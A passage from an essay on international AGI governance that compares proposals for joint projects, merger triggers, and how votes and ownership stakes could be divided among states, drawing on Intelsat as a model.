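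Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. The proposal does not settle whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones. Joint safety research would be a smaller step, and Chatham House says an international body would need privileged access to companies' best models to do it. This would concentrate much less power than a merger, but it would not end the race.

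Governments could also wait to merge their projects until AI reached an agreed level of capability. Another proposal in the series would have the United States pause frontier development for a month at that point and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short, considering that the International Seabed Authority still hasn't finished its mining rules. Governments would have a better chance if they settled the terms of a merger before anyone knew who would be ahead. Otherwise, the leading developer would want to delay the trigger and its rivals would want to bring it forward. Bostrom notes that some AI companies have already committed to step aside and support a competing project under certain conditions, but a government could make the condition binding on all of them.

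### Dividing control instead of risk

A joint project still has to divide votes, profits and access to its models. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, one vote per state, and votes partly based on contributions, but expects the United States to reject all three because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. US allies would then have a right to be consulted and could leave the project. The option to leave matters most for countries such as the Netherlands, which supplies essential chipmaking machines.

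Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a more exact division. It tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, partly because several governments could restrain one another in a way that a purely American project would not. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Its ownership would draw on several of the rules for dividing risk:

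| Owner | Stake | Similar rule for dividing risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Shares based on present strength |
| Eight other founding members | 15% | Concessions to countries that could block the deal |
| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% | Half in equal national shares, half by population |
| Later investors | 23% | An auction |

W has three-quarters of the world's people and nearly all its governments. It would get almost 9% of the project in the third row, compared with 75% of a budget divided by population.

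The model for this plan is Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that member states' votes depended on how much they used the system, and that an American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat worked, but Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network.

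Votes are also harder to divide than units. With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the last 23% and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so only the other founding members could block a major decision it supported, by withholding their agreement.

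In a joint project, a larger stake may bring no extra influence. Suppose X has 52% of the votes, Y has 18%, and Z and W have 15% each, and decisions need two-thirds. X needs only one partner, and any of the other three is enough, so Y's extra 3% gives it no more influence than Z or W. If the budget were divided instead, 3 extra units would always let their holder do more or sell more.

W would also lose the power to leave its own units unused. With 15% of the votes, it couldn't stop X and Z from running the project at the full 100 units. One remedy would be to require that governments representing most of the world's people separately consent before the project could raise its yearly risk.

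These details matter more if the project succeeds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether whoever first builds AGI could in effect become a world government. The terms in the joint project's draft treaty are temporary and must be replaced by permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the country with 52% might see little reason to accept less. Before joining, the other members would need to secure a default, such as a halt to training more capable models until everyone agreed on new terms.
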